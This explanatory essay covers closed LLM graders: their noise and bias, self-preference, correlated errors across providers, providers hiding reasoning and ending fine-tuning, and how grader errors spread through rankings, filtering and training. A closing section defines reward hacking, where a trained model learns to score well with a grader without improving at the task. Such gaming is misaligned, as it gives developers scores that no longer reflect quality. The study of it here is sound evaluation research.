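# Closed-source LLM graders: how their errors go uncorrected, and how to audit and version them

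## What a closed grader is and which corrections its users can make

A grader is a large language model (LLM) that judges a piece of work. The literature also calls it an "LLM judge". Teachers use graders to mark essays, researchers use them to score benchmarks, and AI developers use them to supply rewards in training. Many graders are closed. Users send work to the company that runs the model and get a verdict back, but they cannot keep a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what it writes), inspect them or freeze them. They can retrain the model only if the company offers retraining as a service.

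Suppose a school arithmetic test asks what a coat costs after a shop cuts its $80 price by 25% and then raises the reduced price by 25%. The teacher writes a rubric, the rule for awarding marks, which passes an answer if the final price is right and the working supports it. One pupil writes that equal changes cancel, so the coat costs $80 again. The teacher puts the question, the rubric and the answer into a prompt, and the grader returns "Pass", adding that the reasoning is clear. The right price is $75, because the cut brings the price down to $60 and a 25% rise then adds only $15. A current model would rarely make this grading mistake, but it is easy to follow, and correcting a subtler one takes the same steps.

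The verdict here is a pass or a fail. With a different prompt, the same model could give a score, such as eight out of ten, or choose between two pupils' answers. The common name for this practice, LLM-as-a-judge, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and two other closed models with human votes on chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

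The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so comparing every pair soon becomes expensive. Single scores avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift more than preferences do when the grading model changes. They also tried adding a reference solution to the prompt, which can be done with any of the three forms.

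### Errors, and the labels that reveal them

Users need a reference label, usually a human judgement, to tell whether a verdict is wrong. OpenAI's guide to evaluations calls a label that a person provides "ground truth". In the coat example, the reference label is the teacher's own "fail". Reference labels can be wrong too. A teacher may misread an answer, and competent people differ on open-ended questions. The human voters in the 2023 study disagreed with one another in up to a fifth of cases. A mismatch between verdict and label is therefore evidence of a grader's error, and it is much stronger evidence on a question with one right answer than on a question of taste.

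Graders make two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Noise is variation between repeated verdicts on the same work, and averaging several verdicts reduces it. Systematic error, or bias, shifts verdicts in the same direction across a whole class of cases, so averaging doesn't reduce it. A simple example, for graders that give scores, is excess severity, where scores are on average lower than a reference standard.

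An experiment on answer order shows how to distinguish random noise from systematic bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked each grader to compare every pair of answers in both orders. The test was hard because the answers were so similar in quality that even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 reached the same result in both orders for 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. Pure noise would have split the inconsistent pairs about evenly, so the imbalance suggests a systematic bias towards the first position. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs. Randomising the order of the answers turns this bias into noise, which averages out over many comparisons.

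Two rates describe a grader's errors on pass-or-fail verdicts: sensitivity, the share of good work it passes, and specificity, the share of bad work it fails. Suppose the teacher labels 100 answers to the coat question and finds 60 right and 40 wrong. The grader passes 57 of the right answers, a sensitivity of 95%, and fails 24 of the wrong ones, a specificity of 60%. It then agrees with the teacher on 81 of the 100 answers, which sounds as good as GPT-4's result in 2023, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show that the grader passes two in five wrong answers.

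### The correction loop

Correcting a grader takes four steps: someone finds an error, finds its cause, changes the grader, and checks the change on new cases. The coat answer can go through all four steps. The simplest case to start with is a school that runs an open-weight model on its own computer.

1. Finding the error takes a labelled sample. The teacher marks some answers by hand, the coat answer among them, and sees "fail" next to the grader's "pass".
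2. To find the cause, a technician gives the model the coat problem without the pupil's answer. If the model replies $75, it can do the sum, and the pupil's argument is probably what tipped the verdict. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4, which misjudged answers to an elementary problem that it could solve when they asked it separately. The technician can also delete the sentence about equal changes and run the grader again, read the model's reasoning in full, and look up the probability it gave to "pass" as against "fail", which tells a close call from a confident mistake.
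3. To change the grader, the technician can rewrite the prompt or train the model further on a few hundred fluent wrong answers with the label "fail", mixed with right ones. Developers have built whole models for this job; *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among them.
4. The check uses answers that played no part in the training. Specificity should have gone up, and sensitivity should not have gone down, because a model that sees too many failures in training may simply fail more of everything. The old weights are still on the disk, so the technician can run both versions on the same answers and put the difference down to the training.

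If the school uses a closed grader instead, the technician can find errors as easily as before, because that takes only verdicts and labels. Finding the cause takes more guesswork. The technician can still withhold the pupil's answer or delete a sentence and see whether the verdict changes, but with the newest models can't read the full reasoning or, in most cases, the probabilities. The technician can still check a change, provided the company keeps serving the same model in the meantime.

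With a closed grader, the technician mainly loses the ability to change the model itself. They can change only its input, unless the provider sells further training. A new prompt may stop the coat mistake in this test, but the tendency behind it remains in the weights and can cause the mistake again under another rubric or in another school.

"Feedback loop" can also mean a loop that amplifies errors, almost the opposite of a correction loop, which feeds errors back so that someone can remove them. Brodsky's *Who watches the AI watchers?* quotes the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, who compares AI systems that evaluate themselves to a microphone held near a loudspeaker: "In any feedback system, errors or noise get amplified." A grader can lack a correction loop and still be in a loop that amplifies its errors.

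### What users can see and change

How well users can look for causes and make changes depends on what the provider exposes, and providers expose less of their newest models. The clearest example is the reasoning that current models write out before giving a verdict. OpenAI does not return this text through its API, the interface programs use to reach the model. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason and offers summaries instead. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, those models never return the raw reasoning either, and return a summary only if the user asks for one. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 explains that this model also omits the summary by default. Withholding the reasoning is a choice about hosted models rather than a requirement of the technique, since OpenAI's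 *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to handle the unedited reasoning of its own open-weight models.

A summary helps, but it may omit the step where the verdict went wrong. The explanation a grader gives with its verdict is even weaker evidence. In the coat example, the explanation cited the clarity of a false argument as a strength.

Token probabilities are the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and for a grader they show how close a "pass" came to being a "fail". Sampling settings such as temperature control how random the choice is, and therefore how much repeated verdicts vary. GPT-6.2 users get neither, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* (November 2026). The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still allow both, but only with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, so users who want to measure the grader's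 confidence from token probabilities must accept verdicts reached without reasoning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Anthropic has removed the sampling settings from Claude Sonnet 5.

Users also have less control over the form of the reply. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the opening words of the model's answer (for a grader, perhaps "Verdict:"), and it rejects requests that force it to reply through a particular tool. Users cannot turn off its reasoning. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for the model recommends written instructions instead of prefilling.

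Hidden instructions are harder to identify. An API user sees the request and the reply but cannot confirm that the model received only the request. Even documented handling of a request can affect grades. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places the text of a request's "instructions" field after the rest of the input, so a rubric sent in that field now follows the essay it applies to. This new order may change the grades, since GPT-4's verdicts once depended on which of two answers came first.

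Last, users can partly control the version. A snapshot is a model identifier tied to one fixed version, while an alias is a name that the provider may point to a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the alias `chat-latest` between late June and late November 2026. A school that graded through that alias could have had five different graders in half a year.

Of the corrections listed, only fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own examples, changes the model's weights. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

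| | Grader whose weights the user holds | Closed grader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | User can inspect, copy and change them | Out of reach |
| Token probabilities | Visible | None on GPT-6.2 or GPT-6 Astra; on GPT-6 Sol and Luna only with reasoning off |
| Reasoning text | Complete, if the model writes any | Summaries at most from OpenAI and from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Hidden instructions | User controls the whole input | User cannot rule them out |
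| Prompt | Free to change | Free to change, with some limits on the form of the reply |
| Sampling settings | Free to change | None on GPT-6.2 or Claude Sonnet 5; users can still adjust how much GPT-6.2 reasons |
| Fine-tuning | Possible at the user's own cost | OpenAI is ending it; available for some Gemini and Claude customers in May 2026, as Sawers reported |
| Version | Fixed for as long as the user keeps the file | A snapshot lasts until the provider retires it; an alias can move at any time |

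### OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning and Evals

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide describes a version of the correction loop in which customers write tests that measure the output, write a prompt, fine-tune the model where that helps, run the tests again on realistic data, adjust the prompt or the training examples, and repeat. The guide now carries a notice that its testing and fine-tuning workflows are moving into legacy documentation. OpenAI began to withdraw both services during 2026.

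OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes how the company is ending fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting. From 2 July it also refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 no customer can start new jobs. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

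That last assurance will not hold for long. The fine-tuning methods covered GPT-4.1 and its smaller variants, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and OpenAI retires the last of these on 14 January 2027. A school that fine-tuned a grader just before the deadline could use it for little more than a week, unless it negotiated dedicated capacity. The methods did not cover any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model, so even before May, anyone grading with OpenAI's newest models could not retrain them through this service.

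OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, prompting has become cheaper and faster, and fewer uses still require fine-tuning. This is only partly convincing for graders. Better instruction-following should help when a grader ignores part of a rubric, but it is less clear that it would help when the rubric was clear and the model misjudged whether the answer met it, as happened with the coat. One customer on the company's forum, writing under the heading *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that OpenAI was cutting costs and thought the decision hurt the main appeal of its services.

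Customers may still be able to fine-tune some OpenAI models through Azure. Microsoft described fine-tuning in its Azure OpenAI documentation in May 2026, but it is unclear which models customers can still train there.

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI also announced the end of Evals, its hosted platform for running a model against labelled test cases. It scheduled existing tests to become read-only on 31 October and the platform to shut down on 30 November. This matters less than the end of fine-tuning because a labelled test set is a file that its owner can run with other software. OpenAI's migration guide (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that runs on the user's own machine and keeps the tests next to the application's code. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring the firm behind Promptfoo, so the tool is not wholly independent of OpenAI.

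The move risks changing a grader's verdicts, because a team has to rebuild the grader inside the new tool, and small differences in the prompt or in how the tool parses the reply can affect the results. OpenAI tells users to validate any rebuilt LLM grader before they base decisions on it. This means checking the grader for errors again, which requires the old labels.

### Whether closed graders really have no loop

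Users can correct some of a closed grader's errors by changing the prompt, without touching the model's weights. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, a closed model, compare two weaker models' answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. It did so in 14 of 20 judgements with the default prompt, 6 with a prompt that made it reason step by step, and 3 with a prompt that included a reference solution.

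The numbers are small, and all three come from the same ten questions, so they do not show how the better prompts would do on new ones. Even the best prompt left three errors. In the same study, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency across answer orders from 65% to 77.5%, but the researchers noted that a more consistent grader is not necessarily more accurate and that the examples might introduce their own biases. Still, a user who labels a sample, revises the prompt and tests it on new work is running a correction loop, though with a weaker tool for changing the grader.

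Another objection, that providers already correct their models by frequently retraining and repairing them, is partly right. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models processed images. A school that used Luna to mark drawings of geometry proofs could have received better verdicts without doing anything, but its marks from before and after the repair would no longer have been comparable. OpenAI advised customers who work with images to run their evaluations again.

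But that loop serves the provider's idea of good behaviour, which OpenAI sets out in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The pupil's claim that equal changes cancel is a false premise, so training towards the new text might make the school's grader stricter about it. It might also have no effect, because guidance on how an assistant should answer people does not settle how strictly it should mark their work. The arrangement does not oblige OpenAI to find or fix the school's error. Fine-tuning was the service that let a customer like the school use its own reference labels to adjust the company's weights.

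Open weights make retraining possible, but most teams that have them seem not to retrain. Sawers quotes the consultant Rinat Abdullin, who finds fine-tuning effective but "too expensive, risky and time consuming" compared with the alternatives. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who sees a small elite of firms training models continuously while everyone else adjusts the prompts, tools and tests around a model they don't change. Jeremy Howard, who helped invent the modern form of fine-tuning, admitted in 2023 that he still did not know how to do it properly for language models. A school that downloads an open grader but never marks a sample by hand will keep passing the $80 coat, just as a school with a closed grader would.

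## Why a closed grader repeats its mistakes

A grader that passes the $80 coat answer today will probably pass it tomorrow, because its weights and rubric stay the same between calls and it has no access to earlier answers unless the user puts them in the prompt. If one pupil's fluent line about equal changes changed the verdict, the same line from another pupil will tend to change it too. A teacher who makes such a mistake can mark the rest of the pile differently after hearing a complaint, but a complaint to the school doesn't change the weights on the provider's servers.

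Grading the same answer several times and looking for disagreement is an easy check, because verdicts vary a little from call to call. Grading it with another company's model is nearly as easy. Both checks catch some errors but can miss systematic ones, because repeated calls all have the grader's bias and other companies' models often share it.

### What averaging removes

Suppose an essay deserves a score of T. On each call the grader returns T + b + e, where b is its constant bias and e is noise that averages zero. The mean of k scores is then off by b plus the mean of k noise terms. Squaring that error and taking its expected value gives

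mean squared error = bias² + noise variance / k

The product of bias and noise averages to zero because the noise does. Dividing by k assumes that the noise is independent across calls.

If a grader has a bias of 60 points on a 1,000-point scale and noise with a standard deviation (SD) of 43 points, one call has a mean squared error of 3,600 + 1,849 = 5,449 and a typical error (the square root) of 74 points. Averaging ten calls cuts the noise term to 185 and the typical error to about 61.5 points. Averaging a hundred cuts the typical error to 60.2, and no number of calls brings it below the 60-point bias. But the average looks more trustworthy with more calls because its standard error keeps shrinking. With ten calls the standard error is only about 14 points, and a user who took that for the margin of error would be confident in a score that is 60 points off.

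With pass-or-fail verdicts, majority voting likewise makes the grader's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. If a grader passes the false coat answer on nine calls out of ten, a majority vote over five calls passes it more than 99% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested majority votes over repeated calls on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs of answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, chose the better answer 46.3% of the time with one call, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. Among the Qwen3 graders, errors on repeated calls had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that the calls always fail on the same pairs. For MiniMax, a family of larger models, the correlation was about 0.7, so a vote could still correct few errors.

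### Repeated scoring in an essay audit

The 43 points of noise in the example come from a real audit. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders from four providers score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked every essay. Each grader scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that became unavailable before the English round. The 110,571 calls cost about $460. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data.

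The graders all marked the same work several times, which human markers rarely do, so Sunkavalli could divide the variation in the Portuguese scores by source. The SDs below are the square roots of the variances.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | SD in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Grader's general severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
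| Grader's severity on a particular question | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |
| Grader's response to a particular essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |

The first two rows come from the questions and essays, and the other four come from the graders. Calling a grader again reduces only the last row, so about 80% of what the graders add stays the same.

A grader's response to a particular essay stays the same from call to call, although it is easy to mistake for noise. One grader keeps marking an essay low while another keeps marking it high. Adding a fixed number of points to all of a grader's scores would correct its general severity but not these errors. The table also can't separate errors that all twelve graders share from real differences in essay quality. If they all overrate essays with memorised quotations, for example, those essays look better than they are, and the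 essay row includes the shared error.

Repetition did make the scores consistent. Sunkavalli measured consistency as essay variance / (essay variance + noise variance / k), where k is the number of calls. Nine graders reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three reached it with two. The ratio doesn't include bias, so a grader that took 200 points off every essay could still be rated perfectly consistent.

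To measure accuracy on the English essays, Sunkavalli compared the graders' error, with up to three calls averaged, with the typical difference between the two trained raters. On one of the four essay sets, the best grader's error was slightly smaller than the raters' difference (2.63 points against 2.74). On the other three it was larger, and the widest gap was 3.54 points against 1.88.

Depending on the grader, between 38% and 100% of the noise came from the temperature setting of 0.7, which Sunkavalli had chosen as typical. At temperature 0 the noise fell, but no grader's average score moved by more than 9 points. Where the provider still offers the setting, a user can therefore remove much of the noise at no extra cost, but nearly all of the bias will remain.

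A user who treats stable verdicts as a sign of quality can choose the wrong grader. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 graders at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest position bias, despite repeat reliability above 0.95. An answer's position shifted its chance of winning from an even 50% by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. A grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes the same combination in graders of computer code and calls it a "dangerous illusion of reliability".

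### Other models make the same mistakes

Asking a second model adds something that a repeated call to the same model lacks, because the second model has different weights. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a grader agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time at a high temperature, while different graders agreed with one another only 76% of the time. How much a second model adds depends on whether the graders fail on different items.

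*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven developers and three sets of 1,000 questions, each with labels from 100 people. In two sets, MNLI and SNLI, the grader decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. The label that most people chose counts as correct. Kohli computed the correlation between each pair of graders' errors, which averaged 0.391 on MNLI.

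A formula from survey sampling turns this into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent graders would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × mean error correlation)

On MNLI, the panel of nine graders provides 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The reasoning is similar to that for repeated calls. When n errors are equally correlated, the variance of their average is the variance of one error times (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) / n. As n grows, that factor approaches the correlation instead of zero, so the shared part of the error behaves like a bias. With a correlation of 0.391, adding more similar graders would never give more than about 2.6 effective votes.

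| Question set | Effective votes of nine graders | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single grader | Effective votes of ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 4.0 |

The majority verdict of the nine graders was right on 72% of the MNLI questions. If the graders had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, it would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 of the questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

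People also make correlated errors, though less so in these data. Kohli's human figures, 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, probably overstate somewhat how independent people's errors are. Kohli sampled ten labels per question from the totals, as if the annotators were interchangeable, so the figures don't capture any habit an annotator carried from one question to the next.

Kohli compares the panel with the best single grader, but finding out which grader is best takes labels. A user without labels would have to pick blindly. The nine graders averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel improves on a blind pick by 4.5 points on average. A panel can also beat its best member, even when the members' votes are far from independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it was more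 accurate than any one of them.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

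These models are a year or more old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for a grader whose different design would lead it to make different mistakes. TypeSafe's Jev returns probabilities over the permitted answers instead of text. They took 84 of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts and gave the same items to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Those graders repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it almost as often, and pooling the graders' votes did not reliably beat the best single grader.

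Some of this overlap may come from the labels. Of the 72 items that Jev got confidently wrong and that several people had rated, the raters disagreed on 62. When graders agree with one another but the human raters are divided, it is less clear whether the graders or the labels are wrong.

### Weaker models get too much credit

Shared errors are especially harmful when one language model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

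The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a key goes wrong in two ways. It credits a wrong answer when the grader makes the same mistake, and it rejects a right answer when the grader is wrong and the other model is not. The first kind of error inflates a model's accuracy and the second deflates it:

inflation = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right

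Suppose a grader has the right answers to 80 of 100 questions, and when it and a model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A weak model gets 50 questions right, including 5 of the 20 that the grader gets wrong. The grader marks those 5 as wrong, but it also marks 9 of the 15 shared failures as right because the answers match, so the weak model scores 54. A strong model gets 90 right, including 15 of the grader's 20 failures. It loses those 15 points and gains 3 from matching wrong answers, so it scores 78. The measured gap between the models is 24 points, while the true gap is 40.

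Kim and colleagues found that every grader they tried overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In practice, graders often work from a rubric or a reference solution, which should weaken the effect because the grader no longer depends on its own answer. Without a rubric or reference solution, a grader is least able to recognise an improvement when the new model is stronger than the grader.

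### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own model's text above equally good text from elsewhere. How often a grader picks its own answer is a poor measure of this, because that answer may be better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore subtracted a reference rate, which was how often three other models picked the same answers. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 52.3% of comparisons with a Llama model of similar size. The three reference models picked Qwen's answer in 54.5%, so it showed no self-preference. The smallest Qwen2.5 model picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the reference models did, but a 14-billion-parameter version did so only 2.1 points more often.

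This correction does not rule out another explanation. A grader that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer regardless of which model wrote the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a grader's own wrong answers with another model's wrong answers and comparing the votes. They reproduced four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

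The remaining effect varied by model. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B still voted for its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers, although that figure comes from only 20 problems. Several other models showed no excess. The result changes the explanation for a grader's errors more than it reduces their harm, because a vote for a wrong answer is an error whoever wrote the answer.

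Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked instead at answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often each of the 20 models, acting as grader, chose its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, by 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own most, by 23 points. Models that were good at telling good answers from bad ones could still be biased for or against their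 own.

Newer models gave a more uniform result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, which holds the quality of the answer fixed. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

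The models showed this preference even with the authors' names hidden, so hiding names is not a sufficient safeguard. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The graders seem to respond to something in the text itself, perhaps its style or the kind of evidence it gives. That would fit earlier findings, reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), that graders favour models that behave like them.

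The medical study judges each grader against the opinions of the other graders, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by physicians. A single model might rank its own answer higher than the others do because it detects a strength they miss. But the eight models cannot all be right. If they were, the ranks they gave their own answers would average 4.5, and the study's win rates imply an average of about 3.4. The physicians' review should help show which models are wrong, and by how much.

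The two larger results conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Roytburg and colleagues counted only votes for wrong answers, mostly by older open models, while the medical study mostly measured how answers that were at least passable were ranked. Self-preference is probably real in current models and varies widely between them, so anyone who has a model grade its own output should measure it for that model.

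### Human markers and stronger graders

Human markers are biased too, so a fair comparison is between the grader and the markers it would replace. In Sunkavalli's English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the LLM graders were spread over 15% to 33% of it. A tired teacher without a shared marking guide might do much worse than those raters.

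One harsh teacher affects a few classes, and most pupils go on to have other teachers, but a single closed model can mark for thousands of schools at once. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar situation in hiring, with firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with well under 1% under random rankings. This gap shows that the firms' decisions were far from independent, though the 20% is not an error rate, because some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable.

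Stronger graders do make fewer errors, and far fewer on questions with a right answer. Norman and colleagues tested graders on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct outcomes. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched the labels 66.7% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, matched them 96.4% of the time. On questions where the labels record human preferences, the same two models scored 83.2% and 84.9%. The gain there was small partly because people disagree with one another about such questions.

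Graders' biases have shrunk but not disappeared. On the LLMBar test, Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest grader's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model. A newer release can also be worse on a particular bias. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias in GPT-5.4 nearly twice as large as in GPT-4o.

As graders improve, their remaining errors also become harder to find. A second strong model is less likely to catch them, because the most accurate models' mistakes overlap the most, and a small labelled sample may not contain any errors. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate on JudgeBench, someone who checked 20 verdicts by hand would have about an even chance of finding no mistakes.

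## How undetected errors become entrenched

When a grader passes the $80 coat answer, one pupil misses a correction. The damage grows if the school then collects passed answers as worked examples for next year's classes. The false claim that equal changes cancel is now in the teaching material, more pupils repeat it, and the grader passes their answers too. A systematic error becomes entrenched when it shapes later models, data, rules or decisions in this way, which makes it harder to notice or undo.

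A grader's error becomes entrenched only when it is systematic, people use the grader's verdicts to select or train something, and nobody consults an independent measure of quality. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained one language model on another's scores.

### Where verdicts go

An auditor can find out where a grader's errors could spread by tracing its verdicts to every place that stores or uses them. At each place, the auditor can ask what would change if the verdict were different, and whether anyone there still looks at the graded work itself. A school that grades only for practice may find that the marks go only to the pupil. An AI developer may find the same grader's scores in a ranking, a data filter and a training run.

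| Route | What carries the error forward | Who could notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rankings | Developers imitate, and buyers choose, whatever ranks high | Readers who look at the top models' answers | Experiments show that a bad model can rank high; the later effects are argued |
| Choice of a model or an answer | The winner goes into use and the losers disappear from view | Users of the winner, or anyone who tests a loser | Shown for choosing among answers, argued for choosing among models |
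| Training rewards | The trained model's weights | Developers who measure its output in another way | Shown in many experiments and one commercial product |
| Data filtering | The documents that remain, and the models that learn from them | Someone who samples the discarded documents | The route is in use; the spread of bias through it is argued |
| Automatic prompt revision | The revised prompt | Anyone who reads the changes | One field report from commercial use |
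| Decisions about people | Lost opportunities, and records that later decisions rely on | The people affected, if they can appeal | Argued |

On most of these routes, some people see the scores and others see the work. A developer comparing two training runs may see only their average scores. A user may see a strange answer but have no way of knowing that a grader rewarded it.

### A toy model of selection

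An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a trait can spread. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs have a trait that doesn't affect their quality, such as a confident opening sentence. A careful teacher would pass 60% of the outputs, with or without the trait. The grader passes 60% of the outputs without it but 90% of those with it. In each round, the developer trains the model to imitate the outputs that passed, so the trait is as common in the next round as it was among those outputs.

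The odds of the trait are the share of outputs with it divided by the share without it. They start at 20/80 = 0.25, and each round multiplies them by 90/60 = 1.5:

odds after n rounds = 0.25 × 1.5ⁿ

| Round | Outputs with the trait | Grader's pass rate | Teacher's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 66% | 60% |
| 1 | 27% | 68% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 71% | 60% |
| 3 | 46% | 74% | 60% |
| 4 | 56% | 77% | 60% |
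| 5 | 65% | 80% | 60% |

After five rounds, about 65% of outputs have the trait, and the grader has rated every round an improvement, although the work is no better than at the start.

Removing any of the three conditions stops or slows this growth. If the error were random, the grader's extra passes would fall equally on outputs with and without the trait, and the trait would stay at 20%. The bias also has to favour something that some outputs have and others lack. If the developer keeps the best-scoring outputs, adding the same number of points to every score wouldn't spread the trait, because the order of the outputs wouldn't change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed bias can't explain why a grader's scores rise during training while a better grader's scores fall, because it shifts the first grader's scores by a constant.

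If the developer reads the verdicts but doesn't use them to select anything, the grader reports 66% in every round. This is six points too high, but the error stays constant.

If a teacher also marks a sample in each round, the developer sees the gap widen from 6 points to 20, but this doesn't slow the trait's spread unless the developer acts on it. If the teacher's verdicts replace the grader's in rounds two and four, the trait reaches 46% after five rounds instead of 65%. It doesn't shrink, because the teacher is indifferent to it. To remove a harmless but useless trait, someone has to mark it down deliberately.

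### Models trained against a grader

Real training resembles the toy model, except that the model being trained can also develop traits it rarely or never showed before. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model learns to score well without getting better at the task.

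In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared graders that reason before scoring with graders that only score. They treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and used its scores on about 164,000 examples to train smaller graders of both kinds. They then trained three language models against those graders for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training grader and gpt-oss-120b scored the models' responses to 1,000 unseen prompts.

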